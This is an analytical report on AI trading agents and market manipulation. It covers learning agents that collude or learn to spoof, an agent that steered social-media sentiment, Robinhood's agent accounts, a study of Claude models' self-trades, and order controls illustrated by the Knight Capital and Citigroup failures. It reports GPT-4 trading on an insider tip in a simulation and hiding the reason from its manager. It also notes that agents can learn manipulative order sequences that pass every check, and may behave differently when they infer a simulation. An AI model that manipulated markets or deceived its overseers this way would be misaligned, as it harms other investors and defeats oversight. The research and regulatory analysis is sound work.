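Several agents in one market can also learn to profit together at other traders' expense. Suppose two traders know that a share trading at $10 is really worth $12. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys the most profitable amount given the other's purchase, each ends up buying about 667 shares at $11.33 and making $444. If each bought only 500, the price would be $11 and each would make $500. But a trader who expects the other to buy 500 can make $562 by buying 750, which leaves the other with $375. Without an agreement, people usually find it hard to resist buying more.

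In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) put Q-learning agents into a richer version of this situation. The agents know an asset's true value and remember only the previous period's value and price. A learning market maker sets the price. Long-term investors buy more when the price is low, and noise traders buy and sell at random, which makes it harder to infer from the price what the informed agents are doing. The agents cannot communicate.

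The reinforcement-learning traders learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more as a result. Goldstein reports that this happened when noise was low and when it was high, for different reasons, but not in between.

With little noise, the price shows fairly clearly whether someone has bought too much. The agents learned a price-trigger strategy: they hold back while the price stays near the expected level, and if it moves too far, they all trade aggressively for a while. In the example, a price of $11.25 instead of $11 would set off a return to 667 shares each, so a one-time gain of $62 would cost the trader who overbought $56 in each later period of the punishment. Dou and colleagues confirmed that large price deviations set off aggressive trading and reduced every agent's profit. The strategy works only if the long-term investors leave the price some way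 from the asset's true value, because if they always corrected it, the informed agents would have little profit to share.

When there is a lot of noise, the agents cannot monitor each other, and their restraint comes from a mistake in learning. Suppose that aggressive trading earns $10 on average and cautious trading $8, and that an agent has estimated both correctly. Each new result has a weight of one tenth in the updated estimate. One unlucky loss of $20 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading to $7, so the agent switches to cautious trading and seldom finds out that it was wrong. A lucky gain of $40 would raise the estimate to $13, but the agent would keep trading aggressively and the estimate would drift back to $10. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

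"Collusion" is a questionable word for the high-noise case, since the agents do not respond to each other's restraint. They make the same mistake independently and happen to benefit. Dou and colleagues find that the extra profits depend on all the agents using equally naive algorithms. A better program could trade more aggressively and take much of the profit. The price-trigger strategy should be more durable because agents using it would punish such a program.

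In both cases other traders face a less liquid market, and prices reflect the asset's true value less accurately. But holding back is not market manipulation in the usual sense, since the agents neither place false orders nor push the price away from its true value.

### Agents that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, studies behavior closer to manipulation. Goldstein says its agents use a more advanced form of Q-learning that lets them anticipate how events will develop. The market also contains trend followers.

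When the asset's true value rises, the agents together buy enough to push the price above that value. The trend followers buy too, and the agents sell to them before the price returns to the true value. The agents profit as the price rises and as it falls, again without communicating. Agents with the simpler form of Q-learning did not do this. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) also identifies these "positive-feedback investors" as the targets of the manipulation.

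The pattern resembles a pump and dump without the false stories, although it begins with a real improvement in the asset's value. This kind of planning may not be necessary. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, Mizuta found in 2020 that a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies strategies and keeps the best, also arrived at a pump and dump in an artificial market with trend followers. The strategy depends on trend followers in both experiments. Goldstein describes the path of the price but not the size of the profits, so it is unclear how many trend followers a real market would need for the strategy to be profitable.

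### Trading and posting at the same time

Software can also produce the false stories in a pump and dump. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent to trade shares and influence social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell, up to a position of 1,000 shares, and picked a number from −1 to 1 to set how negative or positive a post would be. A small language model then wrote the post, so the agent controlled its tone but not its wording.

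The market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund over five days, and the agent's own orders could affect prices. A second program, the sentiment trader, read a sample of posts about once a minute, estimated whether their mood was positive or negative, and traded accordingly. Its feed also contained many posts that Byrd had generated beforehand from the real orders. None of the posts went online.

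The agent earned an average of $803 per test with posting, about 50% more than the $533 it earned without it. Posting improved its results in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the sentiment trader.

The evidence for this is weak. The sentiment trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 per test, so hardly any of the extra $270 came from the trader that the posts were supposed to mislead. The posts might still have helped by making that trader move prices, but Byrd did not measure this separately. Results also varied so much between tests that the $270 is only about 1.4 standard errors, treating the 180 tests of each version as independent. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The agent was also tested on the same hour of data it had trained on.

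The experiment does show how easily someone could connect the two activities. The agent did not need to understand language or other investors, because it could have learned from any effect the tone had on its profit. The sentiment trader never learned to distrust the feed, and Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that can learn to do so.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents are more reliable guides to real markets than experiments on people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm has no awareness of being in one. This is true of Q-learning, because its table of estimates gives the same action for the same state whether the information comes from a simulation or a real market.

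But this addresses only half the problem, because the simulated market may differ from the real one even if the agent is identical. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and as a proof of concept.

The most obvious difference from real markets is the opponents. In Byrd's spoofing experiment, nine traders each lost about $757,000 a day and never changed their rule. A real firm would have switched its program off, probably on the first day. Real programs also use more information. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with order-book imbalance among the important ones. False orders should therefore affect real programs, but less than they affect traders that use little else. The JPMorgan traders spoofed for eight years, so they were evidently still able to mislead some people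 or programs.

Training time is another obstacle. In the experiment with two market makers, the programs chose almost entirely at random at first and did so less as they learned. If such a program made one decision every five seconds on a real exchange, it would take about 15 trading days before only half its choices were random, and about 150 before only one in a thousand was. It would bear the losses from its mistakes in the meantime. The 500 training rounds that Tsaknaki and colleagues used would take 195 trading days if run one after another, at the length they assume for each. Ten days were enough in Byrd's spoofing experiment, but that agent had only six actions and a handful of yes-or-no facts to learn from.

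Firms can avoid most of this cost by training a program on past data or in a simulator, and Cartea and colleagues expect them to do so. But the program then also learns the quirks of its training data. When Byrd tested the posting agent without a sentiment trader, its profit averaged more than $500 in the hour it had trained on and about $20 in a half-hour later the same day.

That drop also shows the problem with keeping a simulation's rules fixed. In most of these simulations, other traders respond the same way throughout, so a correct estimate stays correct. Real markets change with the news, the time of day and the arrival of competitors. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) tried to make the setting more realistic by calibrating the predictability of returns and the agents' price impact. Their agents behaved qualitatively like fully informed traders but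 in some conditions fell short of them quantitatively. The direction of an agent's learned behaviour may therefore carry over to real markets better than the size of its profit.

Finally, hardly any of these markets has a broker that blocks orders, an exchange that asks questions or a regulator that imposes fines. Such checks could stop an agent, but they might not teach it anything. A learning program connects a penalty with an action only if the penalty affects its reward soon enough. Sarao pleaded guilty six years after the flash crash, and no trading program trains for that long on one decision. If a distant fine is the only deterrent, the program will learn much as it would with no deterrent. The firm that owns the program, however, can anticipate the fine and change the reward in advance.

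The Nasdaq test by Cartea and colleagues is the best evidence that the danger extends beyond simulations. It uses the probabilities of trading in real order books, under which a market maker can profit by shifting the balance of buy and sell orders. The test shows an incentive to spoof, but it doesn't show that a program has learned to spoof with real money.

These experiments also leave out credit. In the spoofing experiment, Byrd fixed the number of shares the agent could hold, so that leverage would not be mistaken for skill. The agent that wrote posts started with no money and could overdraw its account without approval, but it could hold no more than 1,000 shares. No agent had to persuade a lender to finance a position large enough to move a real market.

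## What language-model agents do with a trading account

The learning programs in those experiments traded only in simulated or replayed markets, but language-model agents already trade with real money, mostly in amateurs' small accounts. The best-documented case is Robinhood, an American broker with roughly 29 million customers.

### What Robinhood allows

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents made by other companies, such as Claude or ChatGPT (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens and funds a separate account for the agent. The agent can trade only in that account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

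The agent works through tool calls, which are requests that the model writes and Robinhood's software carries out. One tool returns share prices, another simulates an order and returns any warnings, and others place or cancel real orders. At first agents could only buy shares and sell those they already held, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Robinhood soon added options, according to The Information, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* quotes the company's announcement that it was adding crypto. Finder, a comparison site that earns referral fees from some financial firms, reports that agents still can't trade futures or place a single order that combines several options.

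In September Robinhood announced a second version, built into its own app, for customers who don't want to connect an outside agent. These customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). They have to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Finder notes that not all customers who use outside agents can yet switch on Robinhood's approval setting, and an outside agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to.

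Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. This figure counts every use of a tool, including looking up a price, although Roberts describes it as agents "transacting".

The amounts traded are small. Finder gives a later count of about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading. If that covers the whole period since the launch, each account has traded about $8,000 on average, and all of them together have traded about 0.15% of what American share markets trade in a single day. In July a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research.

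### Can the agent borrow?

Robinhood doesn't explain in its launch announcement or its overview of agentic trading whether a customer can apply to borrow in an agent's account. It tells customers that an agent has access only to the money they deposit, which suggests that the agent can't borrow. Robinhood's *What's margin investing?* explains that a margin account lets a customer reuse the proceeds of a sale before the payment has settled, but that the customer must apply separately to borrow and meet the eligibility requirements.

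Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, warns that anyone who opens the agent's account as a margin account could lose more than they put in. So Robinhood was prepared for margin accounts in the test, but the agreement doesn't set the terms for customers. If customers can borrow for their agents, the usual margin rules would let them hold positions overnight worth about twice their own money in the account. The customer would still have to apply to borrow, and none of the tools Robinhood first listed for agents lets an agent request credit.

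Options provide leverage without a loan. Suppose an option to buy 100 shares at $10 each costs $50. An agent with $5,000 could buy 100 of these options, covering 10,000 shares worth $100,000. It would profit if the share price rose enough, and could lose no more than the $5,000. That is a bigger bet than an ordinary margin loan would allow, but still small in most markets.

Robinhood also offers a credit card for agents, which its *Agentic Credit Card* describes as a virtual card on the customer's existing Gold credit card account. The agent finds something to buy, goes to the checkout and fetches the card number to pay. The customer must approve each purchase or set a monthly limit. An agent with this card spends borrowed money, but Robinhood presents the card as a way to buy things like sneakers and cake ingredients or to book a restaurant, and Robinhood's instructions contain nothing about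 paying for trades.

### Other brokers and professional traders

Webull, a competing broker, also lets customers connect outside agents. According to Finder, it allows agents to trade futures, so they may reach high leverage there without a loan. Moomoo opened to agents in April. Its American chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could account for about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year, though he has an interest in promoting the idea.

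Professional traders are more cautious. Investment teams interviewed for S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* use AI to summarise research and find information, but leave the decisions to people. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes large firms that use language models nearly everywhere but don't let them trade real money on their own. Bond desks mostly use agents to gather and analyse information, according to Newmoney's *Οι AI agents μπαίνουν στα dealing rooms*. In the same article, Michael Roberts, who runs corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, says that agents could be trading bonds within two years, but that experienced people will still have to be involved to prevent uncontrolled behaviour. St. Clair (2026) reported in late November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that traders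 also cite the risk of rogue agents.

The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* describes one exception, an exchange-traded fund launched in the summer of 2026 whose investment decisions come from its manager's own AI agent.

Amateurs give agents more freedom than banks do. A bank would bear the losses from its own agent, whereas Robinhood's customers, not the company, bear the losses from theirs. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents, and members of Congress have asked the SEC how it oversees such accounts.

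### Seconds against microseconds

A language model can't compete with high-frequency traders because it writes its answer piece by piece, often after reasoning at length. If a model produces 100 word fragments a second and needs 300 to consider a trade and write the order, it takes three seconds. The fastest firms on Eurex react in about a millionth of that time. In the E-mini market of May 2010, about 300 contracts changed hands every three seconds, more than half the quantity usually waiting at the best price, so the order book the model read would be out of date by the time it finished writing.

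A model can still write a program to do the fast trading, and retail customers already use AI assistants to build automated strategies from written instructions. But high-frequency firms also need specialised hardware and a direct connection to the exchange. Robinhood instead passes its customers' orders on to trading firms and exchanges. In Robinhood's employee test, scheduled tasks could run at most once a minute.

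Language models are too slow for high-frequency trading, but that is a poor reason to think they couldn't manipulate a market, because much manipulation doesn't require such speed. Smith and Nowak spoofed the metals markets by hand, Eisenberg took nearly an hour to inflate the price of MNGO, and Hwang built his positions over months. Three seconds per decision would have been fast enough for any of them.

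### Agents as followers

Agents might also make manipulation easier for other people. Hindustan Times describes Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor whose agent looks for large, aggressive options trades that probably come from institutions, then joins in to try to profit from the momentum. Robinhood plans to offer agents a paid service that detects which shares people are talking about on social media. A pump and dump depends on buyers who react to rising prices or exciting stories, and an agent with instructions like these would react even if its owner hadn't noticed the price or the story.

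The danger would be greater if many agents reacted in the same way. Roberts raises the possibility that they could move into or out of an asset all at once. Trading contests suggest that agents running on different models behave differently. In Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests. Bloomberg reports that under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418. Agents using the same model with similar instructions for thousands of customers might still behave alike, but these contests didn't test that.

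The models in Alpha Arena started each contest with $10,000 and together lost about a third of their money. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Bloomberg reported these results in May 2026, so newer models may do better. The two-week contests were also too short to separate skill from luck. Still, a lender would have little reason to finance a large position for a program with this record. The contests provide no evidence about manipulation, because $10,000 is far too little to move the share price of a large technology company.

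### Two Claude models under observation

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how language models behave as traders. It used a simulated order book and included 1,680 sessions in which an Anthropic model did a legitimate job, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to buy a set quantity cheaply in half of the sessions and acted as a market maker in the rest. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own waiting orders and its recent trades, and replied with new orders.

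Some sessions had pre-trade controls that could reject an order, and some instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Afterwards, software searched the record for several patterns associated with spoofing and for trades in which the agent was both buyer and seller.

Neither model triggered an alert while buying. In market making, every alert came from the agent trading with itself. This can easily happen by accident. For example, an agent might have a sell order waiting at $10.01. If the price rises and the agent offers to buy at $10.02 without cancelling the old order, the exchange may match the two orders. Doing this deliberately is called wash trading, which regulators forbid because it makes a market look busier than it is. The study didn't measure intent, but carelessness seems the more likely explanation because these models had no evident reason to trade with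 themselves.

| Model and instructions | Market-making sessions without controls | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills without controls | Two-sided fills with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 30 | 10 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 30 | 2 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 120 | 2 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 120 | 1 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Two-sided fills measure how much useful market making the agent did. They are the smaller of the quantity bought and the quantity sold, averaged over the completed sessions. The stronger model traded more and traded with itself far more often. The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable effect on its fills, but it reduced Haiku's fills with no detectable benefit.

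There could be no alerts with the controls on, because the controls reject any order that would trade with one of the agent's own. Sonnet still attempted such orders 16 times. The controls prevented the self-trades but didn't make the agent more careful, and a broker that looked only at the alerts would miss these attempts.

The controls also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Most of this reduction probably came from a limit on how many different prices the agent could have orders waiting at, which accounted for 63 of the 89 rejections. A broker that blocked only self-trades would probably have prevented much less legitimate trading.

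In some sessions, the simulated prices responded to the balance of waiting buy and sell orders, so misleading orders could have been profitable. Neither model raised alerts detectably more or less often in these sessions. The models may have detected the opportunity and not used it, or they may not have detected it.

### Refusal and deception

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a manipulative strategy that would escape the study's detection rules. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, objected that the task was to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers tried only one wording of the request, which stated the aim openly. Automated searches that used no language model found strategies that the study's conduct rules missed, so one model's refusal protects a market only from people who depend on that model to find such strategies.

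A model may also help with part of a scheme if it doesn't see the whole. In Byrd's experiment with social media posts, the language model only had to write a post with a given tone, while a separate program decided how to trade. This gives a model much less reason to object than the request Sonnet received did.

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a fictional company in a simulation. The company was doing badly, and the model was under pressure to improve its results when it received a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip and consistently hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager.

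Insider trading is a different offence from creating a false price, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the two studies don't show that newer models trade more honestly, because they tested the models under different conditions. GPT-4 was working for a failing company, and it had an opportunity to trade on inside information and a reason to lie to its manager about it. Haiku and Sonnet had routine jobs without those pressures. A fair comparison would put the newer models in GPT-4's position.

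Other recent studies address narrower questions. Nandi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pandey and Rajwal of how language models judge cases of market abuse, but a model that recognises an offence in a written case may still commit one while pursuing a profit. They also cite *ReguSim* (2026), by Luo and colleagues, which records an agent's reasoning as well as its orders. This should help to distinguish deliberate manipulation from a mistake. But prices in *ReguSim* don't respond to the agent's orders, so the agent can't profit by moving them.

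### What a 12-minute session can miss

Short tests are bad at finding rare behaviour. About 600 of the sessions in *TradeGauntlet* had no pre-trade controls, and none of these raised an alert for anything except self-trading. A model that spoofed in one session out of 200 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no cases in 600 independent sessions. At a rate of one in 200, 200,000 accounts each running one session a day without those controls would produce about 1,000 cases a day. There is no evidence that the true rate is close to that high, but the study is too small to rule it out. Many sessions also shared the same simulated price path, so the 600 sessions contain less information than independent ones would.

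Hwang made his most desperate purchases after years of growth, when his positions were about to collapse. A model that makes only 12 decisions can't build up a large position, lose most of its owner's money over several weeks or learn which of its tricks work. The agents also traded only one asset, had no loan to repay and held no contract in another market that would gain from a distorted price. The other traders in the simulation didn't adapt to them.

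Both models came from one company and ran with their extended reasoning turned off. Longer reasoning might help a model avoid careless self-trades, but it might also lead the model to find that misleading orders are profitable. The researchers also did not train either model on its trading profits. A firm that did so would give the model some of the same incentives that led Byrd's learning agent to spoof, and it is unknown whether the model would still tend not to manipulate the market after that training.

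Goldstein's argument that an algorithm is unaware of being in a laboratory is also weaker for language models. A language model may infer from the description of its situation that the market is simulated. It could then behave better than it would with real money, or it could behave worse because nobody can get hurt in a simulation.

Records from real accounts would avoid several of these problems. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did, so the company could study agents' conduct across far more trading than any of these experiments covered. The figures in its announcements cover accounts and tool use, not conduct.

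## Checks on orders before and during trading

The order checks in *TradeGauntlet* prevented self-trades but also somewhat hindered useful market making. In a real market, different companies run a series of such checks on an order. Suppose a program at a trading firm wants to buy 900 shares at up to $10.05 each, when the latest price is $10.

### At the trading firm

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require firms to check a program's orders before sending them to an exchange. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. Its version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is in the Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets.

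A price collar rejects orders that are too far from the market price. If a stock trades at $10, a 5% collar lets through a bid of $10.05 but not a mistyped bid of $100.50. Other limits cap the value of each order and the number of shares in it. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends, which protects the exchange from a program stuck in a loop. A throttle counts how many times a strategy has run and disables it after a set number, until a designated employee turns it back on.

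RTS 6 contains no figures for these limits, so each firm chooses its own, but it must count orders towards them as soon as it sends them. If a firm with a limit of $50,000 counted only completed trades, its program could send ten orders for $9,000 each before the first one traded and end up with $90,000 of shares.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued non-binding guidance on who may override these checks. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss, from hard blocks, which stop the order. The trader must not be able to lift a hard block or get round it by splitting the order. Under RTS 6 a firm can still release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk department has checked the order and a designated person has approved it.

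ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. That might slow down a careless person, but it would do little to slow an autonomous trading agent, which can retype an order instantly. If the agent can dismiss soft blocks itself, the firm effectively has only its hard blocks.

### Testing and kill switches

RTS 6 also requires firms to test a trading program in an environment separate from the real market before using it. The tests must show that the program does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management must approve its use, and the firm must set limits in advance on the program's orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it trades on. Once a year, the firm must also test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and trades of the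 past six months.

These requirements suit a program with fixed rules, but a reinforcement-learning program that continues to learn from its trades will not behave tomorrow as it did in the test. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. It leaves firms to judge when that has happened. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for complying with the rules.

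RTS 6 still applies when a person approves each order, if a program chose the order's price, quantity or timing. A program that only points out an opportunity is exempt, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade. A bank whose language model suggests trades to its staff may therefore face none of these requirements.

While a program is trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team both have to watch it. The firm also needs a kill switch ("kill functionality" in RTS 6) that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every exchange. The firm must be able to trace each order to its program and client so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the others.

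A kill switch cancels orders, but it can't reverse completed trades. A firm that stops a program halfway through a strategy may be left with a large position and nothing managing it. RTS 6 therefore requires plans for handling the remaining positions and for shutting a program down without causing disorder in the market.

### At the broker

In the United States, brokers have the main legal duty to check orders. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*). The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. According to Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, these brokers must reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

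If the broker has set a credit limit of $50,000 and the customer has used $40,000 of it, the order for 900 shares passes, because it costs at most $9,045. A second order of the same size would exceed the limit. This limit is separate from the margin checks that lenders make.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains the details of the rule. The broker has to reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange, so sending the order and quickly trying to cancel it is not enough. The checks apply to all orders, whether a person typed them or a program generated them. Only the broker may change a credit limit. It can raise one after a customer has hit it, but should record why. The broker's chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply with the rule.

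The rule sets no dollar amounts, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists ways brokers have misused that freedom. Some set limits that were too high for their business or that they could not justify. Others had no procedures for lowering limits they had raised temporarily, or exempted certain types of order from their price checks. Some failed to add up the messages that one customer sent through different connections.

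The rule also has gaps that matter for retail customers' agents. It doesn't cover a retail broker that sends its orders through another broker. The second broker is covered, but it can treat the retail broker as a single customer, with one credit limit for all of that broker's clients together. Any limit on an individual agent then depends on the retail broker's own policy. Orders that go to an off-exchange dealer don't have to count towards the credit limit. The rule also doesn't cover futures such as the E-mini, which the CFTC regulates separately.

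### At the exchange

Under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down, American exchanges keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either side of that average for S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares above $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

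For the small company in the example, the band would run from $9 to $11, so an order that lifts the price to $10.05 stays well inside it. If buying or selling pressure still holds the price at the edge of the band after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share halts trading in it for five minutes. Because the band follows the price, it stops sudden jumps much better than slow rises, such as the one in ViacomCBS, whose price Hwang pushed up over months.

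European exchanges have similar mechanisms. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility but lets them set the thresholds.

The last check covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards. The index hit the 7% level on four days in March 2020. No halt applies to rises, so this check can't stop anyone from pushing the market up.

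| Check | Threshold | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft block at the firm | The firm's choice | The trader |
| Hard block at the firm | The firm's choice | A designated person, for one trade, after the risk department has checked it |
| American broker's credit limit | The broker's choice for each customer | Only the broker |
| American price band | 5% or 10% for most shares above $3 | No trader or broker |
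| American market-wide halt | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | No trader or broker |

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new scheme for retail orders. To take part, Knight had written software for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

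The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to one of the router's eight servers. A technician had forgotten to copy the new software to it, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched this function on. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the old function without it.

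When retail orders arrived at the eighth server, it therefore kept sending smaller orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others it didn't own.

Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 customer orders. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The router had a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account and exceeded its $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to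 anything that could block an order.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the opening. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and lagged behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty function, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

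In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Its program had market access, billions of dollars in buying power and a large effect on prices, but Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule (SEC (2013)).

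### Citigroup

Citigroup had many more checks than Knight, and several of them worked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader in its London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the dollar field. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

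The trader checked one box on the screen, which showed −58,000,000 because a price feed was unavailable and the system had used −1 as the price. The figure looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with a single click. One of them should have shown the total value of the basket, but it showed only that market data was missing.

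The remaining controls were hard blocks, which cancelled every order in the basket worth more than $2 billion or covering more than 200 million shares. A last pop-up showed that about $196 billion of orders was left, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading algorithm rejected some orders | 284 | $189 billion |
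| After suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion, with $1.4 billion already sold |

The algorithm began to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Controls in the trading system suspended 242 of the orders, most of them for generating too many messages. The other 42 kept trading until the trader noticed a strange position in another system and cancelled everything at 9:10, about 14 minutes after submitting the basket. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had dropped to just over 4% below its previous close. The algorithm's slow pace probably helped Citigroup, since a faster program could have sold far more in 14 minutes.

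Human monitoring did almost nothing to stop the orders. The team that usually watched them was on leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. They were calling the bank's trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed its colleagues 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

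The most important missing check was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that it would have prevented the incident. Another check suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% early in the pandemic and had not reviewed it since. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. Its *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the bank tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order passed through all of them.

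Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks, the bank had lowered its limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and put a hard block of $4 billion on baskets. The block would stop a repeat of the $444 billion mistake, but a mistaken basket of $3 billion would still get through. The new basket limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what the bank actually sold while European markets fell.

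### What an order check can judge

Order checks are best at catching mistakes, such as those Knight and Citigroup made. Each check compares an order, or a short run of orders, with a numerical limit. This works well against misplaced digits, programs stuck in a loop and positions that are too big for the firm.

Size limits also make deliberate manipulation harder, a point the FCA makes about basket limits. Under the square-root law, an agent whose broker limits it to $25 million could expect to move the price of a share that trades $1 billion a day by only about 0.3%, if daily volatility is 2%. The limit is less useful in a thinly traded share, where $25 million might be more than a day's volume.

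The checks can't detect why somebody is trading. A price collar treats a purchase of 900 shares the same way whether the buyer wants the shares or owns a contract that pays out if their price rises. A false order can pass the checks if it has an ordinary price and size and enough money behind it. Smith and Nowak entered their false orders by hand, so a limit meant for runaway programs would not have stopped them either. The SEC's staff therefore describe watching for manipulation as something brokers must do after the trade.

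A pattern spread over several accounts is also hard to catch. Each broker applies its credit limits to its own customers and cannot see what an account's owner is doing at other brokers. Archegos' banks had this problem even though they knew their client personally.

A program that learns by trial and error treats a rejected order as an action that earned nothing, so it will learn to send orders that pass the checks. This is useful if the aim is to limit order size. But the program gets no signal that a profitable series of orders is wrong if each order passes. Byrd's agent learned to spoof through a series of individually ordinary actions.

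### A kill switch for the whole market

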